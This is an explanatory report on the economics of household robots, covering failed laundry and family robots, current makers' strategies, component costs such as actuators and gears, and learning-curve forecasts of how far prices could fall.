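The Japanese company Seven Dreamers developed Laundroid, a cabinet meant to sort and fold a load of clothes by itself. It was expected to cost about $16,000, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. At that price, a machine that lasts five years has to save 3.2 hours a week to be worth buying. Two average adults spend only 2.4 hours a week on all their laundry, so Laundroid would have been a bad purchase for them even if it had worked perfectly.

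FoldiMate, founded in 2010, planned to charge around $1,000 for its laundry-folding machine. The owner had to clip each garment on by hand, and the machine couldn't fold socks, underwear or sheets. A commenter on the forum MetaFilter, in *Laundry requires so little, and I despise it so much*, thought it "only a modest improvement on hand folding", but a modest improvement would have been enough. If clipping took ten seconds and folding by hand takes thirty, FoldiMate would have saved our family up to 27 minutes a week, and a $1,000 machine needs to save only 12 to be worth buying. The company closed in 2021 without selling one, so nobody knows whether households would have thought it worth the price.

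Neither failure shows that one chore is too few. Robot vacuums also do a single chore, and iRobot has sold more than 50 million of them, according to Asplund, who credits the simplicity of vacuuming, the low price and how little owners had to change their habits. iRobot still filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after Amazon's attempt to buy it fell through.

The best-known early general-purpose robot was the PR2, built by Willow Garage, a California research lab founded in 2006. It had wheels and two arms, and in 2010 researchers at Berkeley taught it to fold towels, at about 25 minutes per towel. At $400,000, it was too expensive for homes. Former Willow Garage employees later started companies that survived by specializing. Savioke's robots delivered items to hotel guests, and Fetch Robotics' moved goods around warehouses. Another spinoff, Unbounded Robotics, tried to sell a cheaper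 general-purpose robot, with one arm, for $35,000. It closed in 2014 because the terms of its separation from Willow Garage put off investors, so its failure is weak evidence about demand.

Jibo offered households too little. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched it in 2014 as a family robot, and it reached customers in 2017 for about $900. Jibo sat on a table, turned its head, talked, told jokes and took photographs. It had no arms, so none of these functions reduced housework, and a smart speaker could answer questions for a fraction of the price. The company sold its assets in 2018. Adding functions makes a robot more worth buying only if people would spend money or time to have those jobs done.

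### The bets that companies are making

1X is betting that one humanoid can do almost everything. NEO's advertised jobs also include unloading the dishwasher and watering plants (Merritt, 2026). 1X can promise a long list early because its remote operators do what the software can't yet do. Vogt, who runs a competitor, thinks that companies promising to replace a housekeeper on day one are "reaching, perhaps". The bet depends on how quickly the software takes over from the operators, and on whether enough customers have chores that a cheaper robot can't do.

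Weave's founders first described a robot that would tidy, fold laundry and look after the home, and promised to ship 30 in the fall of 2025, according to Y Combinator's *Weave Robotics*. The company instead began with Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot that started as an internal prototype for the mobile robot, as eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports. Isaac 0 was therefore a step toward a broader robot, and Weave could test its arms and software on customers' clothes in the meantime.

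Isaac 1 can't run the washing machine or dryer, according to TechRadar's *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry*. Moving wet clothes to the dryer takes a person only a couple of minutes, but someone has to be at home when the wash finishes. A robot that did all the laundry could start a load after its owner left for work and have the clothes in the drawer by evening.

Sunday is adding chores to its robot, Memo, one at a time, and says laundry is the first of many. According to humanoid.guide, the company calls a chore "solved" when the robot does it reliably in changing conditions, within limits stated in advance. 周 reports that Sunday called its trial in 20 homes the largest of its kind so far, but the trial covered only folding. The laundry results came about eight months after Memo's unveiling. If three more chores each took that long, Memo would be doing four by the middle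 of 2028. Sunday expects to go faster because it trains several skills at once.

Asplund expects Memo to sell for less than $10,000. At $10,000, it would have to save our family two hours a week to be worth buying. Folding the laundry would save 40 minutes a week, so Memo would also have to do most of the dishes.

The Bot Company also wants to start with a few frequent jobs, but Vogt has ruled out starting with dishes or laundry. People are particular about both, a mistake can ruin something, and the robot would compete with machines that households already own. His disagreement with Sunday and Weave is less direct than it sounds, because both have so far avoided the wash, the riskiest part of laundry, where one wrong setting can ruin a wool sweater.

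Vogt would rather start with what he calls "a thousand small things", and early tests involved tidying up toys. In one, a prototype put away 48 of 49 toys in 30 minutes, and the people watching wanted to buy it. A person could do the same job in about four minutes. Even if the robot did this every evening, it would save less than half an hour a week, worth roughly $460 a year. That isn't enough to justify the price of just under $10,000 that Asplund expects, so the robot would have to do many other small chores too. Vogt's company has raised about $300 million, but the robot's design remains unclear. Sacra's profile describes something like a low coffee table on wheels with one arm, while Asplund, also writing for Sacra, describes a machine about six feet tall that moves on treads.

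Nori relies on its customers to expand the range of chores its A3 robot can do. It says owners train the robot with a laptop app and can share the skills it learns through a marketplace. If it takes five hours to teach the robot a chore that saves 20 minutes a week, the owner needs 15 weeks to get the teaching time back. Sharing would spread those five hours over everyone who downloads the skill. But a skill taught in one kitchen has to work in another, and robots are worst at transferring skills to new settings. Each batch is also only about a hundred robots, so few owners will be available to teach skills.

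Nori's A3 costs $1,688, so it needs to save its owner only about 20 minutes a week to be worth buying. Each of its arms can lift only 1.5 kilograms, which rules out a full laundry basket, but one or two chores would be enough, provided the owner enjoys teaching the robot or can download skills that work.

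## What does it cost to build one?

The more a robot costs, the more chores it has to do to be worth buying, and its price has to cover at least its parts. Estimates of what a humanoid's parts cost differ by a factor of more than ten. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid today. *Race to Infinite Labor*, from the investment bank William Blair (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer et al., 2026), puts the average at about $100,000. But *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that the parts of one robot, the G1, cost $8,976.

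The G1 is a mid-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, examined the robot's design and spoke to manufacturers of every component.

Unitree's accounts support the low figure. *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the company took in 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 of them, or about 158,000 yuan each. 郑 (2026) reports in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* that Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 63.18%. The average humanoid therefore cost about 58,000 yuan ($8,400) to make, including labor and factory overhead. That average mixes cheap models with expensive ones, so it can't exactly confirm the G1 estimate, but Unitree clearly spends far less than $100,000 per robot.

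McKinsey's range may be out of date. In *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*, Gonzales (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs gave the same range of $30,000 to $150,000 in 2024. Gonzales warns against using it for 2026. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because Western companies mostly build larger robots, in small numbers, and pay their suppliers more for parts.

Long-range forecasts have also held up poorly. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) put the cost of a humanoid in high-income countries at around $200,000 in 2024 and forecast a fall to $50,000 by 2050. Five months after publication, 1X was taking orders for NEO at $20,000.

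Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects what the parts for two kinds of humanoid robot will cost in 2035. An advanced model, 165 to 180 centimeters tall and weighing 65 to 80 kilograms, would have $11,000 of parts. An entry-level model, 120 to 140 centimeters tall and half the weight, would have $3,900.

| Source | Machine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | A humanoid in a high-income country, 2024 | About $200,000 |
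| Sparenblek and colleagues | Average humanoid, 2026 | About $100,000 in parts |
| McKinsey | Typical humanoid today | $30,000 to $150,000 in parts |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Unitree G1, 2026 | $8,976 in parts |
| Roland Berger | Advanced humanoid, 2035 | $11,000 in parts |
| Roland Berger | Entry-level humanoid, 2035 | $3,900 in parts |

### Where the money goes

Actuators are the biggest expense in every estimate. McKinsey estimates that they make up 40% to 60% of the bill of materials, compared with 10% to 20% for sensors, 10% to 15% for computing, and 5% to 10% each for the battery and the structure. For a robot with $30,000 of parts, that is $12,000 to $18,000 for the actuators and at most $4,500 for the computer. According to Sparenblek and colleagues, Tesla has put the actuators' share at about 56% for Optimus. Knuhtsen and colleagues use 50% to 70%. The estimates differ partly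 because one analyst may count the hands or the force sensors as actuators while another lists them separately.

Other industries buy computers and batteries in huge numbers, which makes them cheaper than parts only robots need, such as hip joints. A humanoid can use the same kind of battery cell as an electric car, and many use Nvidia's off-the-shelf Jetson computers.

A humanoid also needs many joints. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) counts 28 to 44 in a full-size robot. Optimus has 28 in its body, and its latest hands add 50 actuators. Dividing McKinsey's figures by 28 joints gives $430 to $640 per joint for the cheapest humanoids and $2,100 to $3,200 for the most expensive. Roland Berger's projection for 2035 comes to $115 to $160 per body actuator in an advanced robot.

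### Inside one joint

Suppose a robot holds a 5-kilogram pot at arm's length, 60 centimeters from its shoulder. The shoulder has to supply a torque, or twisting force, equal to the pot's weight times the distance:

5 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 29 newton-meters

This leaves out the weight of the arm itself, which can easily add a third. A motor small enough to fit in a shoulder spins fast but twists weakly, so the joint needs gears that trade speed for torque. With a gear ratio of 100:1, the motor has to supply only 0.29 newton-meters, compared with 2.9 at 10:1.

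The choice of gears largely determines what the joint costs. Robot makers have traditionally used strain-wave gears, also called harmonic drives, which provide a high gear ratio in a small space. A thin steel cup with 200 teeth on its outside sits inside a rigid ring with 202 teeth. An oval plug inside the cup presses it against the ring at two opposite points. Each time the motor turns the plug once, the cup turns backward by two teeth, a hundredth of a turn, which gives a ratio of 100:1. The gear has almost no play, so the arm stops almost exactly where it should.

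The cup is the expensive part, because it has to bend twice with every turn of the motor without cracking. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a process of about 13 steps for making it, with hours of heat treatment and teeth cut to within microns. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect the process. Its Chinese rival Leaderdrive sometimes charges a third as much, but after more than 20 years of work, it still has a reputation for less reliable gears.

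Unitree uses a low-ratio planetary gearbox instead, in which several small gears circle a central one. Many factories can make these on ordinary machines. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the resulting actuators are up to 80% cheaper than strain-wave ones, and that their gears are 95% to 98% efficient, compared with 85% to 90% for strain-wave gears.

The cheaper gear requires more torque from the motor. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. The same motor would have to produce ten times the torque at a 10:1 gear ratio as at 100:1, and so would generate about a hundred times as much heat. Unitree has to use a larger motor, which is still cheaper than a strain-wave gear, but heat remains a problem. Early G1s could hold 2 kilograms with their arms outstretched for only a few seconds, and then needed about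 half an hour to cool. With better motors and cooling, a G1 can now hold 5 kilograms at arm's length for about a minute, or carry it with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes.

Lifting a pot onto a shelf takes a minute or less, but holding a stack of plates while the other hand makes room in a cupboard takes more than a minute.

Gears also affect the cost of sensing force, according to humanoid.guide. If someone pushes on an arm with strain-wave gears, friction keeps most of the push from reaching the motor, so the arm needs a separate torque sensor to detect it. With low-ratio gears, the push reaches the motor, and the robot can estimate the force from the motor's current at no extra cost.

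Knees, ankles and calves often need a straight push rather than a twist. Tesla uses planetary roller screws there, in which threaded rollers between a rod and a nut turn the motor's rotation into a strong push. Half of the 28 body actuators in its Optimus robot are linear. Few companies make these screws to the necessary standard, and McKinsey expects demand from humanoids to exceed their supply.

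The remaining parts of an actuator each cost less, but they add up. Most joints now have two encoders, which measure position on either side of the gears so that the difference shows how far the gears have twisted. An actuator also has bearings, a circuit board that controls the motor, and a housing that carries heat away. humanoid.guide counts more than a hundred bearings, encoders and torque sensors in one robot.

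Each humanoid's motors contain 2 to 3.5 kilograms of strong rare-earth magnets, according to Sparenblek and colleagues. Even at $100 a kilogram, these cost at most $350, so supply is a bigger concern than cost. China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and has restricted exports, and Musk has said the shortage affected production of Optimus.

Hands have the same problems on a smaller scale. A finger motor has to be tiny and light but strong enough to grip, and few companies make suitable ones. humanoid.guide puts hands at less than a fifth of the bill of materials. Touch sensors add to the cost because most come from startups and laboratories, and there is no standard design. The sensors that measure force at a wrist or ankle need individual calibration, and no car or phone factory makes anything similar.

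### Wheels instead of legs, grippers instead of hands

The best-known cost breakdown by body part is for Optimus Gen 2, an earlier version of Tesla's robot. It totals about $55,700, with $21,300 for the legs and feet, $16,300 for the arms, $9,500 for the hands and $8,600 for the torso and battery. Articles attribute the breakdown to Morgan Stanley, but the bank's public summary of its forecasts doesn't include it, so the figures are secondhand.

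In the table, a motorized base that can raise and lower the robot's body replaces the legs, and two grippers replace the hands. The assumed prices are $2,500 for the base and $1,000 for the grippers.

| Part | Humanoid | Wheels and grippers |
|---|---|---|
| Legs and feet, or wheeled base | $21,300 | $2,500 |
| Hands or grippers | $9,500 | $1,000 |
| Arms | $16,300 | $16,300 |
| Torso and battery | $8,600 | $8,600 |
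| Total | $55,700 | $28,400 |

The parts now cost about half as much, for a total of $28,400. Doubling the assumed prices of the base and grippers would add only $3,500. But the total is still more than three times what Weave charges for Isaac 1, which has wheels and claws. The two arms now account for 57% of the total, so a company that wants to sell a wheeled robot for $8,000 also needs much cheaper arms than Tesla's.

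Grippers are usually lighter than hands, and every kilogram removed from the end of a 60-centimeter arm reduces the load on the shoulder by about 6 newton-meters. The shoulder can then use a smaller motor, which makes the arm lighter. A wheeled robot uses no power to stay upright, so it can run longer than a legged one on the same battery.

Removing the legs saves much less on a robot with cheap legs. Unitree sells the R1-D, a two-armed robot without legs, from $4,290, only 12% less than its cheapest walking humanoid, the R1 Air, at $4,900. Gonzales cautions that the two aren't directly comparable, since the R1-D is meant for developers, and prices don't always follow costs. Still, legs probably add far less to the cost of a small robot with planetary gears than to the cost of Optimus, which uses roller screws.

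A wheeled robot can't follow its owner upstairs, so a family with bedrooms on the second floor would have to carry the laundry up or keep a robot on each floor. A person can bend down to pick up a sock and stand on their toes to reach a high shelf, but a wheeled robot needs a lift or very long arms to do both. Long arms are expensive because a joint needs twice the torque to hold the same pot twice as far away. The base must also be wide enough to keep the robot from tipping over, so it may not fit between a bed and a wall.

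Grippers can't do some jobs that need several fingers. To use a spray bottle, a hand has to hold it with some fingers and pull the trigger with another. Scissors are just as awkward, and a gripper can't turn a pen around without putting it down. This matters for scrubbing bathrooms, one of the chores people most want a robot to do. But Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lock and spread peanut butter with simple grippers, so fingers may matter less than these examples suggest.

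Roland Berger expects hands to become much cheaper by 2035, costing $1,400 for an advanced robot and $333 for an entry-level one. If that happens, durability will be a stronger reason than price to choose grippers. Advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in heavy industrial use.

### From parts to price

A company that has bought $8,000 of parts must also pay to assemble the robot and fix any defects. Figure said in April 2026 that just over 80% of its finished Figure 03 robots passed their final tests the first time, Gonzales reports. The rest needed more work, and finding a loose cable in a finished humanoid can take longer than installing it did. Materials make up about 80% of Unitree's production costs, and labor and factory overhead account for the rest. A company that builds fewer robots or pays Californian wages would probably spend more.

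Safety certification is mostly a fixed cost. Sparenblek and colleagues list UL 3300, an American safety standard for service robots, and ISO 25785-1, an international standard still in development for robots that have to balance. Roland Berger thinks that existing standards don't fit humanoids at all and that new ones will take at least two to three years. If testing and approval cost $3 million, a company would have to add $3,000 to the price of each robot if it sold 1,000, but $30 if it sold 100,000. A robot on a stable wheeled base should be easier to certify.

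American companies can also face higher costs for parts. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, parts can cost 20% to 40% less from Chinese suppliers than from Western ones. Security rules and export controls can force Western companies to avoid Chinese suppliers for critical components, which Roland Berger says makes those components two to three times as expensive.

Costs other than building the robot take a substantial share of NEO's $20,000 price, which includes a three-year warranty and support. Industrial service contracts typically cost 5% to 10% of a robot's price, presumably each year, so a contract at the low end would cost 1X $3,000 over three years. The table also uses assumed selling costs of 6.5% of revenue, the share Unitree spent in the first nine months of 2025, and $700 per robot for delivery and setup.

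| | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Warranty and support for three years | $3,000 | $17,000 |
| Selling | $1,300 | $15,700 |
| Delivery and setup | $700 | $15,000 |
| Assembly and factory overhead, 20% of production cost | $3,000 | $12,000 |

On these assumptions, 1X would break even on each robot if NEO's parts cost $12,000, leaving nothing for research, remote operators or profit. To put $2,000 from each sale toward research, it would have to cut the cost of parts to $10,400 or find savings elsewhere.

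Selling could easily cost much more. Unitree sells mostly to organizations, while 1X has to persuade households to buy something new. UBTech, a Chinese competitor that also sells consumer robots, spent about 40% of its revenue on selling in 2024. At that rate, selling each NEO would cost $8,000, and 1X could afford only about $6,600 of parts. According to Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, UBTech's gross margin is only about 30%, so its selling costs alone exceeded its gross profit.

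Warranties are the hardest cost to predict because no household has owned one of these robots for three years. Home use is lighter than factory work, so NEO's hands should last longer than industrial ones. But if NEO's hands cost as much as those on Optimus Gen 2, replacing one pair under warranty would cost almost half the price of the robot.

### Can anyone sell a $20,000 humanoid above cost?

Unitree's humanoids cost about $8,400 each to make in 2025 and sold for an average of about $23,000. The company as a whole made an underlying profit of 590 million yuan on revenue of 1.699 billion yuan, a margin of about 35%, after paying for research, sales and administration. It also sells a larger humanoid, the H2, at a list price of $29,900.

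Much of this advantage comes from the parts Unitree develops and makes itself, including motors, gearboxes, hands and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that its motors can cost as little as 30% to 40% of equivalent Western ones. Unitree's four-legged robots also lower the cost of its humanoids, because the two share some joints, electronics and software. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, so it orders parts in much larger quantities than 5,500 humanoids alone would justify.

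Unitree's customers aren't households, though. Research and education bring in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. A university lab wants a robot to test its own software on and has engineers who can repair it. Researchers may also be less sensitive to price, since comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. A 63% margin in that market doesn't mean a company could earn the same from families.

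NEO's $20,000 price has to cover 44 joints in the hands alone, a long warranty, Californian wages for the workers who make it, and people who take over when its software fails. But NEO weighs only 66 pounds, which puts it in the lighter of Roland Berger's two classes, so its motors can be smaller. 1X also improved the motors by using thick, square copper wire, which packs more metal into the same space and reduces heat.

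1X could probably get the cost of parts down to $12,000 per robot if it built tens of thousands. Sparenblek and colleagues expect $20,000 to $30,000 for a typical humanoid once a company makes more than 10,000 a year. The first NEOs will almost certainly cost more to build and support than their buyers pay, and 1X's investors will cover the difference.

### How a humanoid can cost $4,900

Unitree's R1 Air costs less than a quarter as much as NEO. If it contained the $3,900 of parts that Roland Berger expects in an entry-level robot in 2035, and parts made up 80% of its production cost, Unitree would spend $4,875 to make each one and earn $25. So Unitree either makes almost nothing on the R1 Air or already builds it for less than that projection implies. Its high margins on humanoids overall suggest that the projection is too high, although a company may accept a thin margin on one model to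 attract buyers.

Small size explains much of the low price. A robot's joints have to move its own limbs before they can lift anything, so a lighter body needs smaller motors, which make the body lighter still. The low price also leaves out things a household would need. The $4,900 excludes tax and shipping, and buyers mostly have to provide the robot's intelligence themselves, as Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* points out. Even the more expensive G1s that companies have put to work mostly carry light boxes, with a person controlling them remotely.

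Nori's A3 costs $1,688, about a third as much as the R1 Air. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 actuators, so if Nori spent half the price on them, each could cost at most about $60. McKinsey's figures imply at least $430 a joint for an ordinary humanoid.

The A3 can use such cheap joints because it lifts so little. Holding its limit of 1.5 kilograms 60 centimeters away takes about 9 newton-meters of torque, less than a third of what the 5-kilogram pot requires. A small motor with simple gears can supply that if the arm is light.

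Nori also avoids most of the cost of developing chore software by letting owners teach the robot. Per robot, that software can cost more than the body. Unitree plans to spend almost $300 million from its stock market listing on AI research. That would add more than $50,000 to the price of each robot if spread over the 5,500 humanoids it shipped in 2025, but less than $3,000 if spread over 100,000.

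## How far could larger production runs lower the price?

A company that builds more robots spreads its research costs over more of them, and each robot usually becomes cheaper to build as well. Workers get faster, suppliers charge less for big orders, and engineers find parts they can simplify or leave out. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Solar panels have followed the same rule, and Our World in Data charts price declines for 66 technologies.

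### The learning curve

If the first unit costs *C₁*, Wright's rule gives the cost of the *n*th unit as

*C₁* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of 20%, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), which means that *b* was about 0.32.

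The parts of Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 reportedly cost about $55,700. To bring a robot's cost down from $55,000 to $20,000, a maker has to cut it by a factor of 2.75. At a 20% learning rate, meaning that cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, this takes ln 2.75 ÷ ln (1/0.8) ≈ 4.5 doublings, so the total number of robots the company has built must grow to about 23 times what it is now. At 15%, it takes 6.2 doublings, or about 75 times as many robots.

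| Target cost | Learning rate of 20% | Learning rate of 15% | 20%, but a quarter of the original cost never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 23 times the output | 75 times | 350 times |
| $10,000 | 200 times | 1,400 times | Never |
| $5,000 | 1,700 times | 28,000 times | Never |

Cumulative production doubles quickly at first because few robots have been built. If the 10,000th Optimus cost $55,000, the 230,000th would cost $20,000 at a 20% learning rate. Tesla's line in Fremont, California, could reach that cost in under three months at its full rate of a million robots a year. At a 15% learning rate, it would need about nine months. Reaching $5,000 would take 17 years of full production at 20%, and more than 270 years at 15%.

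Tesla is a long way from that rate. In October 2026 Musk said the company had started "early production" in Fremont and would probably need a year or longer to reach a million robots a year (Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

### Which learning rate applies to a robot?

Published learning rates range from about 5% to 40%. At 40%, the price of the $55,000 robot would fall to $20,000 after output grew fourfold. At 5%, output would have to grow more than 800,000-fold.

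Among comparable products, the Ford Model T followed Wright's rule quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), and historians usually put its learning rate at about 15%. Ford kept the car's basic design for almost two decades, whereas Tesla is still changing parts of Optimus. Lithium-ion battery cells and solar panels have both had learning rates of about 20%. Reliable rates for small electric motors are scarce. Factories have long made motors by the billion, so the motors in even a million robots would add little to the total.

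Industrial robots are the closest relatives, and the boldest forecast about them turned out badly. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, calculated a learning rate of about 50% for the investment firm ARK. ARK forecast that a robot would cost less than $11,000 in 2025 and that factories would buy 3.4 million of them that year. They installed a little over 600,000, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). (IFR is the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body.)

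The price forecast seems to have failed too. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the average robot cost about $31,000. ARK had expected prices to fall 50% to 60%, which implies a starting price of $22,000 to $27,500, so the average may even have risen. Inflation and a shift to larger or better robots could explain some of that. Even so, a learning rate estimated from past prices failed within eight years, although the industry had decades of data.

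*Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, similarly showed that learning rates changed over time in eight energy-related technologies.

A single rate is an especially poor fit for a humanoid, because its parts are at very different stages. Battery cells, cameras and computer chips will keep getting cheaper, but the car and phone industries set the pace, and a robot maker can't speed it up by building 50,000 robots. Actuators, which account for 40% to 60% of the cost of parts, and force sensors have hardly any other market, so building more robots could lower their cost a great deal.

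The last column of the table assumes that the computer, battery and structure make up a quarter of the $55,000 and don't get cheaper, while everything else falls by 20% each time output doubles. Under these assumptions, reaching $20,000 takes 350 times the output, and reaching $10,000 is impossible because the fixed quarter alone costs $13,750.

That column is too pessimistic, because Unitree already builds whole humanoids for about $8,400 each. It did so mainly by designing smaller robots with simpler gears, and the learning curve doesn't account for such design changes. In *Arcadian*, a university group (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) published plans for a humanoid about one meter tall that costs approximately $6,800 to build without mass production. Its frame is 3D-printed plastic with metal embedded for strength. A company that wants a $5,000 robot is more likely to get there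 by designing a small, simple one than by building a big one 1,700 times over.

Early price drops may also come more from research than from production. Investors put $40.7 billion into robotics companies in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2023, according to McKinsey. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* recommends modeling the effects of research and production separately when the two grow at different speeds. It also warns that the learning curve holds only for products already on the market, and that costs can rise before then.

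### Volumes, prices and buyers so far

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to the research firm Counterpoint. That took the 2026 total past 38,000 (HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*).

Other counts of humanoid shipments differ a good deal. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counts 22,000, Smart Analytics Global counts 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)). This is probably partly because the trackers define "humanoid" differently. Counterpoint, for example, includes Galbot's two-armed robots on wheels. All the trackers agree that shipments are growing very fast and that nearly all the robots are Chinese. AgiBot and Unitree together account for about three-quarters of the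 market.

Average prices have fallen steeply. IDC, another research firm, put the industry's 2025 revenue at about $440 million from about 18,000 robots (CGTN (2026)), or roughly $24,000 each. That average is already below the $37,000 that IDTechEx expects for 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. However, IDTechEx may be leaving out small models.

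Unitree has led the fall in humanoid prices. Its first humanoid, the full-size H1, cost around $90,000 in 2023. The G1 followed in 2024 at $16,000 and the R1 in 2025 at $5,900, and the cheapest version of the R1 now costs $4,900. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* reports that the average price at a leading manufacturer, probably Unitree, fell about 70% in two years, from about $85,000 to $25,000, and treats the drop as an experience curve.

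Most of that fall comes from selling smaller robots. The G1 is about 1.3 meters tall and the R1 is smaller still. The H2 is a fairer comparison because it is about as tall as the H1. Its price of $29,900 is still an impressive drop of two-thirds in under three years, although the H1's price may have included a large profit.

Very few of these robots go to homes. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 19% went to service and guidance jobs, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, which leaves at most 3% for everything else, including homes. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

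HSBC, by contrast, estimates that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories, but it doesn't mention households either. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that estimate and one from Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot. Zhou thinks that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, that only a few thousand were doing any work, and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

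This limits what home robots can gain from the boom. A home robot can do most chores on wheels but has to grip things all day, whereas a robot that dances on a stage needs good legs and hardly uses its hands. Cheaper shoulder and elbow joints will help both, but the hands, which Musk calls the main problem with Optimus, will get cheaper more slowly if most of the robots sold barely need them.

Forecasters expect the growth to continue. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a similar projection of 500,000. The research firm Omdia expects 2.6 million a year by 2035 (China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026)).

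About 70,000 humanoids will have shipped in 2025 and 2026 combined if the fourth quarter matches the third. If yearly shipments then grow at a steady rate to the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, the total will reach about 1.1 million by the end of that year, which is four doublings. At a 20% learning rate, parts that cost $30,000 today, the bottom of McKinsey's range, would then cost about $12,000. At 15%, they would cost about $15,600.

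By the estimate for NEO in the discussion of costs, a company can spend about $12,000 on parts for a $20,000 home humanoid without losing money, not counting research or remote operators. On these assumptions, the industry would reach that parts cost in 2030. But the calculation treats the whole industry as one company, and much of what Unitree learns about building robots stays at Unitree. 1X would benefit from shared suppliers but would have to solve its own assembly problems.

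### Could car factories build a billion robots?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that growth could be much faster. Assuming robots become good enough to do many of the physical jobs people do now, he estimates that running one would cost less than a dollar an hour and that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

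Todd thinks car factories could supply the robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If factories converted half of that capacity by weight, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion. He thinks this could happen in under five years, and points out that American car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

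Todd starts with a robot that costs $100,000. At a 20% learning rate, a thousandfold increase in production would cut that to about $10,000. A robot contains only about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks the cost could eventually fall by another factor of ten, to $1,000. He then doubles this to $2,000 because the parts for fine movement may stay difficult to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the calculation to a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production and finds that costs would fall by 97.5%, to about $2,500 for a $100,000 robot.

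At those prices, almost any useful home robot would be worth buying. Even a $2,500 machine with no running costs would pay for itself over five years if it saved its owner half an hour a week.

Todd estimates that scaling up would take far longer without converted factories. If production doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it takes 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. At 30% a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound for companies that are growing well, it takes 44 years. He guesses that advanced AI could make this growth two to ten times faster.

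There are already small signs that the car industry is converting to robot production. Tesla is adapting a former car plant to build Optimus, and the German car parts supplier Schaeffler is cutting 3,460 jobs while investing €400 million in humanoids, HumanoidMegaHub reports. But the weight of a factory's output is a poor measure of what else it can make. Most of a car's weight is steel, glass and rubber, and a press that stamps doors can't cut gear teeth to within microns.

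One of Todd's readers made a related objection, that the final factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on many smaller suppliers nearby, and a shortage of a single part can stop production. The reader expects robots to take 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production, because machines with so many precise joints still need handwork and individual calibration. The reader had in mind a robot with 240 degrees of freedom, more than three times as many as NEO has. Unitree's output makes 20 years look too long for simpler robots, but the point about suppliers is still a good one.

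The wartime comparison has another weakness. The car companies switched to planes and tanks because the government had promised to buy them, but nobody has promised to buy a billion robots.

### Gears, magnets and materials

McKinsey sees little supply risk for ordinary motors, bearings, cameras and battery cells, because other industries already buy them in bulk. It expects bottlenecks in strain-wave gears, roller screws, magnets and force sensors. Production of strain-wave gears is hard to scale up because a new factory needs special tools, precise measuring equipment and lengthy testing before customers will trust its products.

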